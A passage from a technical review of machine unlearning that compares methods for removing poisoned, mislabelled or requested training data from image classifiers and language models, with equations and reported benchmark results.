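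Yoon and colleagues avoid this problem by filtering out generated stand-ins that resemble the known examples and relearning on the rest. They also scrub all the stand-ins they filter out, so their good results with 3% of the group known don't show that scrubbing a few images is enough to make the model forget the rest of the group.

### Corrective unlearning

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens without such a filter. Corrective unlearning repairs a model after someone discovers that part of its training data was wrong or manipulated, when only a sample of the bad data is known. The forget set here is all the manipulated data. Unlearning succeeds if the model gives the *correct* answer on new inputs of the affected kind and stays accurate on everything else.

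They tested two kinds of manipulation on image classifiers:

- In the poisoning attack, called BadNet, they turned 0.3% of the pixels white in the bottom right corner of some training images and labelled those images as class zero. The trained model then assigns any image with this mark, the trigger, to class zero.
- In interclass confusion, they took half of the images from each of two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and gave them the label of the other class.

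The experiments manipulated 1% of the training data, or 500 images, except for confusion on CIFAR-10, which needed 10% to have a clear effect. The share of manipulated examples that was known ranged from 10% to 100%, and the known examples were chosen at random.

Retraining from scratch without the known examples did not help against the poisoning attack until the developers knew at least 80% of the poisoned images. A new network could learn the trigger from the remaining hundred or so. Retraining worked steadily better against interclass confusion as the share of known examples rose. Fine-tuning and SCRUB both use the remaining data to preserve utility, and they also did poorly against poisoning when that data still contained much of the poison.

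The exception was Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which removed the trigger with only 10% of the poisoned images known. SSD does no training. For each weight $w_i$ it estimates how strongly the known examples depend on the weight, $I_{K,i}$, and how strongly the full training data does, $I_{D,i}$. It then shrinks the weights that matter disproportionately for the known examples:

$$w_i \leftarrow \min\!\left(\frac{\lambda I_{D,i}}{I_{K,i}},\, 1\right) w_i \quad\text{if}\quad I_{K,i} > \alpha I_{D,i}$$

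The parameter $\alpha$ determines which weights change, and $\lambda$ determines by how much. If $\lambda = 1$ and a weight matters 800 times as much for the known examples as for the full data, SSD divides it by 800. The 450 undiscovered poison images hardly affect the calculation, because $I_{D,i}$ is an average over all 50,000 images.

SSD failed completely on interclass confusion. Goel and colleagues attribute this to a difference in where poisoning and confusion lie in the network. With poisoning, a few weights had importance ratios as high as 800, but with confusion no ratio reached 200, so SSD had no small group of weights to shrink. Even against poisoning, SSD reduced accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 images by an average of 8.9 points.

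*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) reduced this damage with a steadier estimate of importance and a different way of choosing $\alpha$. The method lowers $\alpha$ step by step until accuracy on the known examples, measured against their poisoned labels, falls below a fifth of its original value. The threshold is above zero because some poisoned images really do belong to class 0, so their labels are correct.

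In the poisoning tests of Goel and colleagues, Potion recovered an average of 93.7% of the accuracy that a network trained without poison would have on triggered images. SSD recovered 83.4%, and retraining without the known examples recovered 40.7%. These averages cover all the tested shares of poisoned examples that were known. When only one poisoned image was known, Potion recovered 68.0%, with large variation between settings, compared with 19.5% for retraining without that image and 18.2% for doing nothing. One example can be enough to remove a whole group's influence, at least when the group shares a simple visual mark.

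### Why regular faults come back

The crossed sevens are more like the poisoned images than like the confused cats and dogs, because they share a small visual feature and all carry the same wrong label. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, argue that such similarity matters as much as the known share of the bad data. They classify data-removal tasks by *discovery rate*, the known share, and *regularity*, how much the bad examples have in common.

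One way to measure regularity is to hold out a bad example, train on the others, and check how often the model gives the held-out example its wrong label. Images with randomly swapped labels have low regularity, because no other image helps to predict the wrong label. Interclass confusion has medium regularity, and a poison trigger has high regularity.

The effect of the undiscovered examples during relearning depends on whether they share a pattern. The model learns a general rule from a few leftover images with a trigger and applies it to every image that has the trigger. Leftover images with random wrong labels mostly teach it wrong answers for those particular images. A shared pattern can also help the owner, who can learn a lot about the other 295 crossed sevens from five of them but almost nothing about the remaining randomly mislabelled digits from five examples.

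The REM method accepts that relearning will teach the fault again and tries to confine it to a disposable part of the network:

1. Add new neurons with random weights to the network.
2. Train the old part to stop giving the known examples their wrong labels. This step uses NPO, the tempered form of gradient ascent, and no retained data.
3. Train the enlarged network on all the data. Every image passes through the whole old part but through only some of the new neurons. Each ordinary image has its own random selection of new neurons, while all the known bad examples share one selection. Training continues to push the old part away from the wrong labels on the known examples.
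4. Delete the new neurons.

The shared neurons should learn the fault strongly. An undiscovered bad image will usually pass through some of them, so the old part should learn less of the fault.

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in each of three ways and averaged the results over known shares from 10% to 100%:

| Method | Correct on corrupted images | Correct on clean test images |
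|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Bad Teacher | 46.2% | 90.2% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Retraining without the known examples | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Potion's average is poor because it badly damaged the network on the less regular faults. REM's lead was smaller in a test that used a different type of network and photographs of house numbers. It scored 73.3 there on a combined measure of repair and utility, compared with 67.1 for gradient ascent and 51.0 for no unlearning.

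The results are less clear than the table suggests about whether the effect of scrubbing spreads beyond the known examples. The paper first describes the middle column as accuracy on the corrupted data, but later as accuracy on the forget set, which includes only the known examples. If the second description is correct, a method could score well on random mislabelling without affecting any undiscovered image. The smallest set of known examples also contained 100 images, far more than five.

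### The closest image tests of random labels

None of these comparisons includes plain random-label scrubbing. The closest method is Bad Teacher, which uses soft labels from an untrained network. It did poorly against both faults when Goel and colleagues tested it, and they point out that random outputs conflict with the aim of giving correct answers. Bad Teacher also preserves the mistake, because its labels for the remaining data come from the original model, which still makes that mistake on undiscovered poisoned images.

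Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reported partly conflicting results in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*. Bad Teacher removed poison from a CIFAR-100 classifier better than their own method, RELOAD, but needed much more computation. On CIFAR-10, RELOAD did well whatever share of the poisoned images the developers knew, including when they knew only 10 of 100.

RELOAD takes the gradient of the loss on the full training data, saved at the end of training, and subtracts the gradient on the data that stays. This leaves the gradient of the examples to be removed. RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent along it, resets the weights it associates most strongly with those examples to random values, and fine-tunes on the remaining data. In the CIFAR-10 test, the remaining data still contained 90 poisoned images, so fine-tuning could have restored the trigger's effect.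 It did not, and a likely reason is that fine-tuning repeats those images fewer times than full training does.

*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) assumes that the training set is inaccessible and works from a sample of corrupted data. Like Model State Arithmetic, it uses arithmetic on the weights.

### Random labels on language models

*Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on whether the effect of random labels spreads to other examples. The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, a language model with seven billion weights, on 21 multiple-choice tasks, 19 of which they name. The tasks include entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), grammar, reading comprehension, mathematics, science questions and everyday physical reasoning. For each question, they kept the right answer and one randomly chosen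 wrong answer, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

They first fine-tuned the model on up to 1,000 questions from one task with the true answers, keeping the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. They then trained it on the same questions with one of the two answers chosen at random, redrawn every epoch, and tested it on other questions from the task. They did no relearning, so the trap did not arise and the test measures only how far the effect of scrubbing spreads.

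Let $a_t$ be test accuracy after training on true answers and $a_r$ test accuracy after training on random ones. Zhang and colleagues measure forgetting in two ways:

$$\text{forget gap} = a_r - \tfrac12, \qquad \text{forget ratio} = \frac{a_t - a_r}{a_t - \tfrac12}$$

The gap is zero when the model does no better than guessing. The ratio is 1 in that case and 0 when random labels have had no effect. The ratio matters because the gap doesn't show how far accuracy fell. If random labels leave a model at 55%, the gap is 0.05 whatever the starting accuracy, but the ratio is 0.89 if the model started at 95% and 0.17 if it started at 56%.

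The model learned to give near-random answers on the training questions, but how far this spread to new questions varied enormously between tasks. The table shows accuracy on new questions after training on random answers to 100 or 1,000 questions:

| Task | What the model has to decide | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 57% | 50% |
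| CB | The same | 61% | 50% |
| MultiNLI | The same | 61% | 79% |
| WNLI | The same, where a pronoun is ambiguous | 97% | 97% |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 59% | 50% |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage | 77% | 50% |
| PIQA | How to do something in the physical world | 71% | 69% |
| SciQ | The answer to a science exam question | 84% | 76% |
| ARC Easy | The answer to an easier school science question | 84% | 86% |
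| ARC Challenge | The answer to a harder school science question | 66% | 50% |

Zhang and colleagues describe entailment and grammar tasks as easier to forget than commonsense and science questions. The table broadly supports this, with exceptions in both groups. The model remained accurate on two entailment tasks, WNLI and MultiNLI, while its accuracy on the harder science questions fell to chance.

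The 50% figures are also less reliable than they look, because Zhang and colleagues stopped each run after 100 epochs or as soon as test accuracy dropped below 50%. A result of 50% may therefore be a momentary low, while a higher figure means the model was still better than chance after 100 epochs of training on random answers.

They conclude that the number of examples doesn't explain the failures, since the pattern was similar with 100 and 1,000. Averaged over the 19 tasks, accuracy on new questions was 69% after 100 random-label examples and 65% after 1,000. But accuracy fell to 50% on eight tasks with 1,000 examples and on none with 100, so more examples did help on some tasks. Even 100 examples is twenty times as many as five crossed sevens.

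Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on random answers to one task and tested it on another. The loss of accuracy depended mostly on how easily the tested task was disturbed, and much less on which task they had tried to remove. After training on random answers to science questions, the model still answered other science questions accurately but gave random answers on entailment. Many tasks lost more accuracy when the random labels came from a different task than when they came from the task itself.

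Forgetting spread further in tasks where the model's internal signals varied less from question to question, which suggests that narrow tasks are easier to remove than broad ones. Zhang and colleagues measured this variation by taking the signals at the end of each question from a late layer and adding up their variances. A task's difficulty did not predict the spread. Low initial confidence in the right answer went with more spread, but the effect was weak enough that the paper's conclusion calls confidence "not predictive".

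Neither measure predicted which individual questions the model would forget. The order in which it learned them helped slightly, because the questions it learned first tended to be the last it forgot.

These measures give a mixed prediction for crossed sevens. The images look alike, which makes scrubbing a few more likely to remove the rest, but the original model classifies them as twos with very high confidence, which makes it less likely. The prediction is also tentative because it extrapolates from text to images.

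Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal signals, then tested them on new questions. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of those signals. The probes were about as accurate after random-label training as before it, even on tasks where the model itself had started guessing. The forgetting was shallow, because the model still contained the information needed to answer.

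The experiment tests whether random labels can remove a skill, which is harder than removing the influence of some fine-tuning data. The model had probably learned most of these skills in pretraining, so a model that never trained on the 1,000 questions would have them too. The result therefore doesn't show that the random labels failed to match a retrained reference.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained on answers that were always wrong instead of random labels, and when they replaced Llama 2 with GPT-J, a model of about the same size, or with the much smaller GPT-2.

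### Newer language models

No direct replication on a newer model appears to have been published. The closest test is by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*. They fine-tuned several language models, including two from the Llama 3.2 series, on questions and answers that included paraphrases of each target question. They then unlearned only the target with eight methods, three of which trained on randomly generated answers, and tested the models on 50 paraphrases.

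In the smaller Llama 3.2 model, which has one billion weights, seven of the eight methods left the answers to the paraphrases closer to the original answers than they had been before fine-tuning. The eighth damaged the model so much that it lost its basic ability to answer. With almost every method, the models' answers to the target question also stayed closer to the original when its paraphrases had been in the training data than when they had not.

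Xu and colleagues regard this as a failure to meet the definition of unlearning. They are right in the few-shot case, where the request covers everything the target represents, but their judgment is too strong when the request covers only one example, because a model retrained without that example would still learn from its paraphrases.

Forgetting may also not spread fully from one language to another. In tests on Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that forgetting often carried over to closely related languages but could weaken substantially across other languages and scripts. It also carried over better in one direction than in the other. An owner who checks only the language of the known examples could therefore miss what the model retains in other languages.

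### Finding more of the forget set first

Alternatively, the owner can search the training data for the other bad examples before unlearning anything. Yoon and colleagues' feature filter could do this on real images as well as generated ones. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with one new input that the model gets wrong because of the fault, and traces the error back to training examples. In the running example, the owner could write a new crossed seven and confirm that the model classifies it as a 2.

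Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction. Let $z$ be the new image with the label the model gives it, $z_i$ a training example, and $\ell$ the loss. With the sign chosen so that a high score means support for the prediction, the influence is

$$I(z_i, z) = \nabla_w \ell(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_w \ell(z_i)$$

The score is high if a training step on $z_i$ would also lower the loss on $z$. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss and corrects for directions in which the loss curves more sharply.

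These scores alone turned out to be poor at finding poison, because many clean images also had high scores. Li and colleagues therefore measure how the scores *change*. They give the new image a random label, alter it by blurring, rotating or recolouring, and compute

$$\Delta_{ij} = I(z_i, g_j(z)) - I(z_i, z)$$

where $g_j$ is one such alteration. An example that caused the error supported the old wrong label, so its score falls sharply when the label changes. The scores of clean examples show no consistent trend. The method repeats this with many alterations and flags a training example if its score drops by more than a set amount in nearly all of them.

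Li and colleagues tested three poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. After they retrained without the flagged images, the attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six cases, compared with three cases for the next best detection methods. Changing only the label found most of the poison but flagged many more clean images, while changing only the image missed much of the poison.

The method still flags many clean images. In an attack that spread a faint pattern over 500 CIFAR-10 images, it found all 500, but only 13.3% of the images it flagged were poisoned, which implies about 3,260 false alarms. Using more new images helps. With a BadNet attack on a small set of larger photographs, the share of flagged images that were poisoned rose from 49.0% with one new image to 66.7% with five.

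Because of the false alarms, the choice of unlearning method matters. Retraining and fine-tuning without the flagged images both worked well, since losing some clean images does little harm. SCRUB and SSD removed the poison but reduced accuracy, and Bad Teacher did not remove it. False alarms would probably hurt random-label scrubbing too, because it would train the model on wrong labels for thousands of clean images. It would be safer to scrub only the examples a person has checked, and to leave all the flagged ones out of relearning.

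Which bad examples the search finds can matter more than how many. Against Witches' Brew, an attack that subtly alters images without changing their labels, the method found only 19.4% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images, but removing them stopped the attack completely. When Li and colleagues instead removed the other 80.6%, the attack still succeeded every time. The 80% threshold that Goel and colleagues found therefore applies when the identified examples are a random sample of the bad data, not when a search targets the most influential ones.

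The new input also matters. When Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training image instead, the search worked on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it found only 8.4% of the poison and the attack still succeeded every time. An owner with five known training examples should therefore look for a new case of the fault before using this method.

### When a search is not enough

Searching text is harder because the same content can appear in many forms. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tested requests to make language models stop reproducing 50 songs or books without impairing their ability to reproduce other works. All or part of one well-known song's lyrics appeared in at least 147 documents in one training corpus, and similar text turned up in places such as code files and a food review.

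Jha and colleagues searched the training data in three ways and passed the results to an unlearning algorithm, SimNPO. Averaged over six models, this reduced the number of passages the model could reproduce by about 21% for those it was meant to forget and by 23% to 26% for those from other works. With one set of search results, another algorithm, UNDIAL, suppressed 98% of the passages to be forgotten but also 84% of the others, averaged over three models. Even when the forget set contained the exact passages used in the test, SimNPO suppressed 99% of them and 86% of the rest. These algorithms don't use random labels, but they also suppressed much of the material the model was supposed to keep, which resembles the spillover that Zhang and colleagues found.

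If the owner of an image classifier still has the training data and plans to relearn on it, it is usually better to find more of the forget set first. This is especially true of regular faults like the crossed sevens, because the model can relearn the rule from a few leftover examples, and the known examples make the others easier to find. If a person can check the candidates, the owner can also correct their labels.

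Relying on forgetting to spread from a few scrubbed examples to the rest makes more sense when the training data is gone or would take too much computation to search. The best evidence that it spreads comes from simple poison triggers and from methods that change selected weights, such as Potion. For random labels, the language-model results are too uneven for an owner to assume it will.

When the bad examples have nothing in common, having a handful of them doesn't help either route much in removing the rest. The owner then has to search for wrong labels in general, although each missed mistake should do little harm beyond its own example.

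## How random labels damage what should be kept

Scrubbing can affect too much as well as too little. Changes that make the model forget the undiscovered crossed sevens also affect genuine twos and ordinary sevens, because the network uses many of the same features for all of them. Random labels can also make the model memorise noise, and they discard any correct information in the forget examples. If clean examples are in the forget set by mistake, scrubbing mislabels them.

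### Shared features

The last layer of a classifier is usually linear. It multiplies a list of features $h(x)$ by a matrix of weights $W$, which has one row per class, to get the logits $z = Wh(x)$. Suppose scrubbing changes only this layer. The gradient on the logits is $p-q$, as before, so a step of size $\eta$ on a forget example $x_f$ changes the weights to

$$W - \eta\,(p-q)\,h(x_f)^\top$$

The logits of a retained example $x_r$ then change by

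$$\Delta z(x_r) = -\eta\,(p-q)\,\big[h(x_f)\cdot h(x_r)\big]$$

The product in square brackets is the overlap between the two images' features. If both feature vectors have length 1, the overlap is 1 when the vectors are identical and 0 when the images have no features in common.

In the four-class example with redrawn labels, the average gradient was $(0.66, -0.22, -0.22, -0.22)$. With a step size of 1 and an overlap of 0.8, the retained example's logits change by about $(-0.53, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18)$. If it belongs to the same class as the forgotten example and the model was 0.91 confident in it, that confidence falls to about 0.83. An example with no overlap is unaffected, but few overlaps are exactly zero because most output layers have a bias term, which acts as a feature that every image shares.

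Same-class neighbours usually have the largest overlap, since a linear layer can most easily give many images one label when their features point in similar directions. The step also lowers the logit of their own label and raises the logit of the second class. For an image of the second class with the same overlap of 0.8, these changes help, and its confidence rises slightly, from 0.91 to 0.92. In the running example, the same class is everything labelled 2, so genuine twos take most of the damage, while ordinary sevens may gain a little.

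Smaller steps don't reduce the damage to the neighbour for a given amount of forgetting. As long as the features stay fixed, every step moves the neighbour's logits 0.8 times as far as the forgotten example's. When the probability of the correct label has dropped from 0.91 to 0.55 for the forgotten example, it is 0.65 for the neighbour. If scrubbing continues until the model guesses uniformly on the forgotten example, the neighbour's probability falls to 0.40. In a real network the earlier layers change too, so the damage depends on the overlap between the two images' gradients over all the weights.

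Li and Ghosh (2023), in *Random Relabeling for Efficient Machine Unlearning*, measured the damage on MNIST without relearning. For each deletion request, they trained the network once on a batch of nine copies of the image, each with a different wrong label. After 600 requests, test accuracy had fallen from 99.02% to 96.99%, while a network retrained without those images reached 99.14%. Accuracy on the 600 removed images fell less, to 97.67%. The retrained network still classified 99.00% of them correctly, so accuracy did not need to fall on either group.

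Li and Ghosh expect the damage to fall mainly on the class of the removed images, which agrees with the derivation. Their figures confirm that the damage spreads to images that should be kept, but they don't break the results down by digit, so we can't tell which classes it affects.

The choice of optimizer made an even bigger difference. Accuracy quickly fell to the level of guessing with Adam at all three learning rates tested, but did not fall at all over 400 removals with AdaDelta, another optimizer that adapts its step sizes. That comparison covers only how well the network still performed, not whether it forgot the removed data, so AdaDelta may have changed the weights too little to forget anything.

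### Memorising noise

A network can protect the neighbours by learning to tell the forgotten image apart from them, but this uses up capacity. Let $v$ be the difference between the output weights for the old label and those for some other label. To keep the neighbour confidently classified while making the forgotten image a toss-up, $v$ has to ignore everything in the forgotten image's features and rely on what only the neighbour has. Compared with a model that is equally confident in both, the shortest such $v$ is longer by a factor of

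$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}$$

where $\rho$ is the overlap. The factor is about 1.6 for an overlap of 0.8 and about 7 for 0.99. Large weights on small differences make the model sensitive to details, such as a smudge, that have nothing to do with which digit it is.

Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, separate useful learning from memorised noise in a simplified network. Each image consists of $P$ patches and has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. One patch contains the signal $y\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the same for every image. The other patches contain a random noise vector $\xi_i$ that belongs to that image alone. The network has one trainable layer of filters, and each filter $w$ for class $j$ splits into three parts:

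$$w = w_0 + j\,\kappa\,\frac{\varphi}{\|\varphi\|^2} + \frac{1}{P-1}\sum_i \zeta_i\,\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2}$$

Here $w_0$ is the random starting value, $\kappa$ measures how much of the signal the filter has learned, and $\zeta_i$ measures how much of image $i$'s noise it has memorised. The analysis assumes that the patches have far more dimensions than there are images, the initial weights and learning rate are small, the retained data outweighs the forget set, and all the original labels are correct.

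For random labels, Tang and Khanna give only the rule for how these quantities change. Let $g_i$ be one minus the probability that the model gives to the label in use for image $i$. If the random draw has flipped the label of every forget image in the batch, the signal changes in proportion to

$$\|\varphi\|^2\Big(\sum_{i\in R} g_i - \sum_{i\in F} g_i\Big)$$

where the sums cover the images in the batch that activate the filter. The retained images strengthen the shared signal and the flipped ones weaken it. At the same time, each flipped image writes its own noise into the filters for the wrong class.

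If the model starts out 99% confident in the true labels, $g_i$ is 0.01 for a retained image and 0.99 for a flipped one, so one flipped image cancels 99 retained ones. The signal weakens and the loss on the retained images grows until the two sums balance. If the network used only the signal and flipped images made up 5% of each batch, the sums would balance at 95% confidence. The retained data thus limits the damage to the signal, and the network can fit the wrong labels further only by memorising noise.

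The assumption of correct labels doesn't hold for the crossed sevens, which were mislabelled and so weakened the signal even before scrubbing. With two classes and a model that is 99% confident in the true label, a fixed wrong label subtracts 0.99 in the formula above. A randomly redrawn label is right half the time, so it subtracts only 0.49 on average. Scrubbing therefore reduces the damage from mislabelled images, but it adds damage when the images are correctly labelled, as in a privacy request.

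Tang and Khanna prove theorems about a different method, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. They show that the signal keeps growing if the weight on the retained data is at least that data's share of the whole dataset. When they lowered this weight in a real network, performance started to collapse before the weight reached that threshold.

Their experiments do include random labels. They sorted images by memorisation score, which is the chance that a model trained on an image classifies it correctly, minus the same chance for a model trained without it. They then built three forget sets of 3,000 CIFAR-100 images each and trained on retained and relabelled images together for ten epochs:

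| Forget set | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on retain set | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most memorised | 9.2% | 82.7% | 63.0% |
| Intermediate | 37.1% | 79.3% | 62.5% |
| Least memorised | 89.2% | 76.4% | 61.3% |

The original model scored 77.2% on the test images, and retrained networks classified almost the entire retain set correctly. The damage was largest for the least memorised images, where there was the least to forget. These images are typical of their classes, so a retrained network gets nearly all of them right. They probably also overlap most with the retained images, though the three test accuracies differ only slightly.

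### Losing what the forget examples taught

A forget example can be useful even when its label is wrong. The early layers learn about strokes and edges from a crossed seven labelled 2, just as they do from any other digit. Retraining without the forget set loses this information too. The loss hardly matters for a few hundred digits out of 60,000, but it can be large when the forget set is large.

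*Forget or Fine-tune?* compares methods for correcting wrong labels. In one extreme case, 60% of a CIFAR-10 classifier's training data consisted of CIFAR-100 photographs with arbitrary CIFAR-10 labels. The original model still reached 95.1% accuracy on the test images, while a network retrained without those photographs reached only 91.0%. Continuing to train the original model on the clean images alone gave 93.2%. Including the CIFAR-100 photographs with new random labels gave 88.4%, the lowest of the four.

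Random labels did relatively well when some of the bad images were genuine CIFAR-10 photographs. With 30% mislabelled CIFAR-10 images and 30% unrelated ones, random labelling gave 89.2% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for fine-tuning on the clean images and 75.6% for retraining. This may be because random labelling keeps the images in the training set, so the network can still use them to maintain its features. But the original model already had 89.3%, so unlearning did not improve accuracy.

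Scrubbing can also damage the features themselves, as the flower experiment by Dolgova and colleagues showed.

### Clean examples in the forget set

A filter that looks for crossed sevens will also catch some ordinary sevens and genuine twos. Suppose a share $s$ of a class ends up in the forget set, the labels are redrawn from all $C$ classes, and the model can't tell these images from the rest of the class. In mixed training, the balance between random and original labels described earlier then puts the probability of the correct label at

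$$1 - s + \frac{s}{C}$$

If 10% of the genuine twos are randomly relabelled among the ten digits, the model learns to give "two" a probability of 0.91 and each wrong digit 0.01, so it still answers correctly. False alarms in mixed training therefore reduce confidence well before they reduce accuracy.

This protection disappears when scrubbing uses only the flagged images, as in Yoon and colleagues' method. Nothing in that phase supports the correct label, so the model moves towards uniform guessing on genuine twos and everything that resembles them. Relearning then has to repair all of this damage with fewer clean examples, because the filter has removed the clean ones it flagged.

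Little direct evidence shows how much damage it does when the filter flags good examples as bad. *Forget or Fine-tune?* tests only the opposite error, in which the filter misses bad examples. Accuracy rose steadily as the share of wrong labels available to the methods went from 25% to 100%. That would favour a filter that flags more examples, but the benefit has to be weighed against the damage from false alarms.

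### How random labels compare with other methods

*MU-Bench* (Cheng and Amiri, 2024) gives the most favourable assessment of random labels. It compared five unlearning methods on nine datasets of images, text, speech and video, with randomly chosen forget sets of 1% to 10% of the training data. It ranked random labels and SalUn, which trains on random labels but updates only selected weights, as the most effective general methods. Both could also forget more data than the other methods before test performance suffered.

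When the model classified film reviews as positive or negative, both methods brought its accuracy on the forget set close to chance and had little effect on its accuracy on new reviews. On CIFAR-100 they preserved test accuracy but, by the benchmark's standard, failed to forget. In speech recognition they removed very little, and in video classification every method left accuracy on the forget set above 90%.

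Cheng and Amiri deliberately left out the retrained reference, partly because retraining is often impossible. Their ranking therefore does not measure closeness to a retrained model. The forgotten film reviews were chosen at random, so a retrained model would classify them about as well as the test reviews. Accuracy near chance is far below that. A model that guesses on the forgotten reviews but does well on new ones must be recognising individual reviews, which means it has memorised noise. The apparent failure on CIFAR-100 may have been closer to the retrained reference than the apparent success on film reviews.

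**Worst-case forget sets.** A random forget set can hide weaknesses. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, search for the examples whose influence is hardest to remove. Each training example $i$ gets a variable $s_i$, which is 1 if the example belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise. With the size of the forget set fixed, they solve

$$\min_{s}\ \sum_i s_i\,\ell\big(w_u(s); x_i, y_i\big) + \gamma\|s\|^2$$

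where $w_u(s)$ are the weights after unlearning the chosen examples, $\ell$ is the ordinary loss and $\gamma$ is a small constant. The solution is a forget set on which the unlearned model still does well.

The selection $s$ is hard to optimize because every change to it changes the unlearned model. Fan and colleagues alternate between unlearning the current selection for ten epochs and moving the selection towards examples with low loss, for about 20 rounds. Their unlearning step uses only the sign of each gradient, which does not change when $s$ changes slightly, so they can ignore how the selection affects the weights. The step uses gradient ascent, so they did not design the resulting forget sets specifically to defeat random labels.

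The search selects typical examples. When it selected 10% of CIFAR-10, a retrained network misclassified none of the selected images, compared with 5.3% of a random selection. In a set of celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour, the search selected many blonde women, a common combination in that data. The table shows how often a membership inference attack classified a forgotten CIFAR-10 image as absent from the training data. It also shows the difference from retraining, in percentage points, averaged over this figure and three accuracy measures.

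| Method | Judged unseen, random set | Judged unseen, worst-case set | Average difference, random set | Average difference, worst-case set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 12.9% | 0.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Random labels | 28.0% | 96.7% | 4.4 | 24.9 |
| SalUn | 16.2% | 96.4% | 1.9 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 11.0% | 0.0% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| SCRUB | 22.4% | 0.0% | 9.9 | 0.8 |

Random labels on the worst-case set hardly reduced the model's utility. Test accuracy was 93.8%, compared with 94.7% for retraining, and the model still classified 98% of the forgotten images correctly. Nearly all of the gap from retraining comes from the attack, probably because the model classifies the forgotten images correctly but with unusually low confidence, whereas a retrained network would be as confident about them as about any typical image.

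Methods that do very little score well on this test, since the right outcome for a typical image is no change. The good scores for fine-tuning and SCRUB therefore don't show that they can forget anything. The test does show that random labels cause a visible change where retraining would cause none.

**Correcting wrong labels.** Random labels do better in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, which measures only accuracy on new images and the time taken. All the bad examples were known, and the methods trained for ten epochs. The table compares random labels, mixed with the clean data, with fine-tuning on the clean data alone:

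| Data and type of fault | Fine-tuning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random wrong labels | 92.1% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% random wrong labels | 87.9% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% confusion of similar classes | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% random wrong labels | 61.6% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% random wrong labels | 36.5% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% wrong labels that depend on the image | 62.6% | 63.9% |
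| CIFAR-10, 30% unrelated photographs | 93.3% | 90.5% |
| Food photographs with real labelling errors | 72.8% | 73.1% |

Most of the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, with half the labels wrong in ways that depended on the image, unlearning with random labels came within about three points of retraining and took 1.15 minutes instead of 15.1. On the food photographs, it came within 1.1 points in about a tenth of the time, though this was a single run.

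Random labels clearly did worse when 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. At that level, relabelled images outnumber clean ones four to one. By the formula for clean examples in the forget set, a model that can't tell the two groups apart would give the correct label a probability of about 0.21 and each wrong label less than 0.01. The correct label would still be the most probable, so random labels probably did worse because ten epochs are too few to learn such a weak signal.

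Fine-tuning alone works well here because the clean data contradicts the faults. Training on thousands of correctly labelled cats corrects what the model learned from a cat labelled "dog". Nothing in the retained data contradicts the label "truck" for a truck, which is why relearning without scrubbing failed to remove that class in the experiments of Yoon and colleagues. Scrubbing helps more when the forget examples have correct labels, but it also does more damage in that case.

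The size of the damage depends heavily on the training settings. On CIFAR-10, with randomly chosen forget sets and the same type of network, Fan and colleagues found that random labels left test accuracy 0.6 points below that of a retrained model, while Tang and Khanna found a gap of 5.3 points. A benchmark ranking therefore reflects the learning rate and number of epochs as well as the method.

### Remedies and what they cost

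**Training on retained data**, during scrubbing or afterwards, is the most direct repair, but it also undoes some of the forgetting, because the features that restore a neighbour also restore the forgotten example. In the linear layer, fully repairing a neighbour with overlap $\rho$ undoes a share $\rho^2$ of the forgetting. That share is 64% at an overlap of 0.8 and 98% at 0.99, where the remaining forgetting depends on the few details that distinguish the two images.

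Li and Ghosh suggest retraining on a few examples of the removed image's class after each request, to repair the model where the damage should be largest. For the crossed sevens, these examples would be genuine twos. Retraining time grows with the size of the class, while their scrubbing step takes the same time however large the dataset is. They also suggest retraining from scratch after a fixed number of requests, such as 600 for MNIST.

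Cheng and Amiri found that processing the forget and retained data together generally worked better than processing them separately, although it took more computation. Their example of separate processing was SCRUB, so the result isn't a direct test of scrubbing followed by relearning.

**Giving the forget examples less weight** reduces both the damage and the forgetting. Fan and colleagues write the combined loss as $\ell_R + \lambda\,\ell_F$, so a smaller $\lambda$ protects the retained data. (In the combined loss given earlier, $\lambda$ multiplied the retained part, so a *larger* value protects it.) If the model can't distinguish the forgotten image from its neighbours, it gives them all the same probability, so changing $\lambda$ can't reduce the damage without also reducing the forgetting.

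SalUn updates only the weights with the largest loss gradients on the forget set. It trains them with random labels and holds the other weights fixed. Tang and Khanna had it update half of the weights on CIFAR-100 and 30% on ImageNet.

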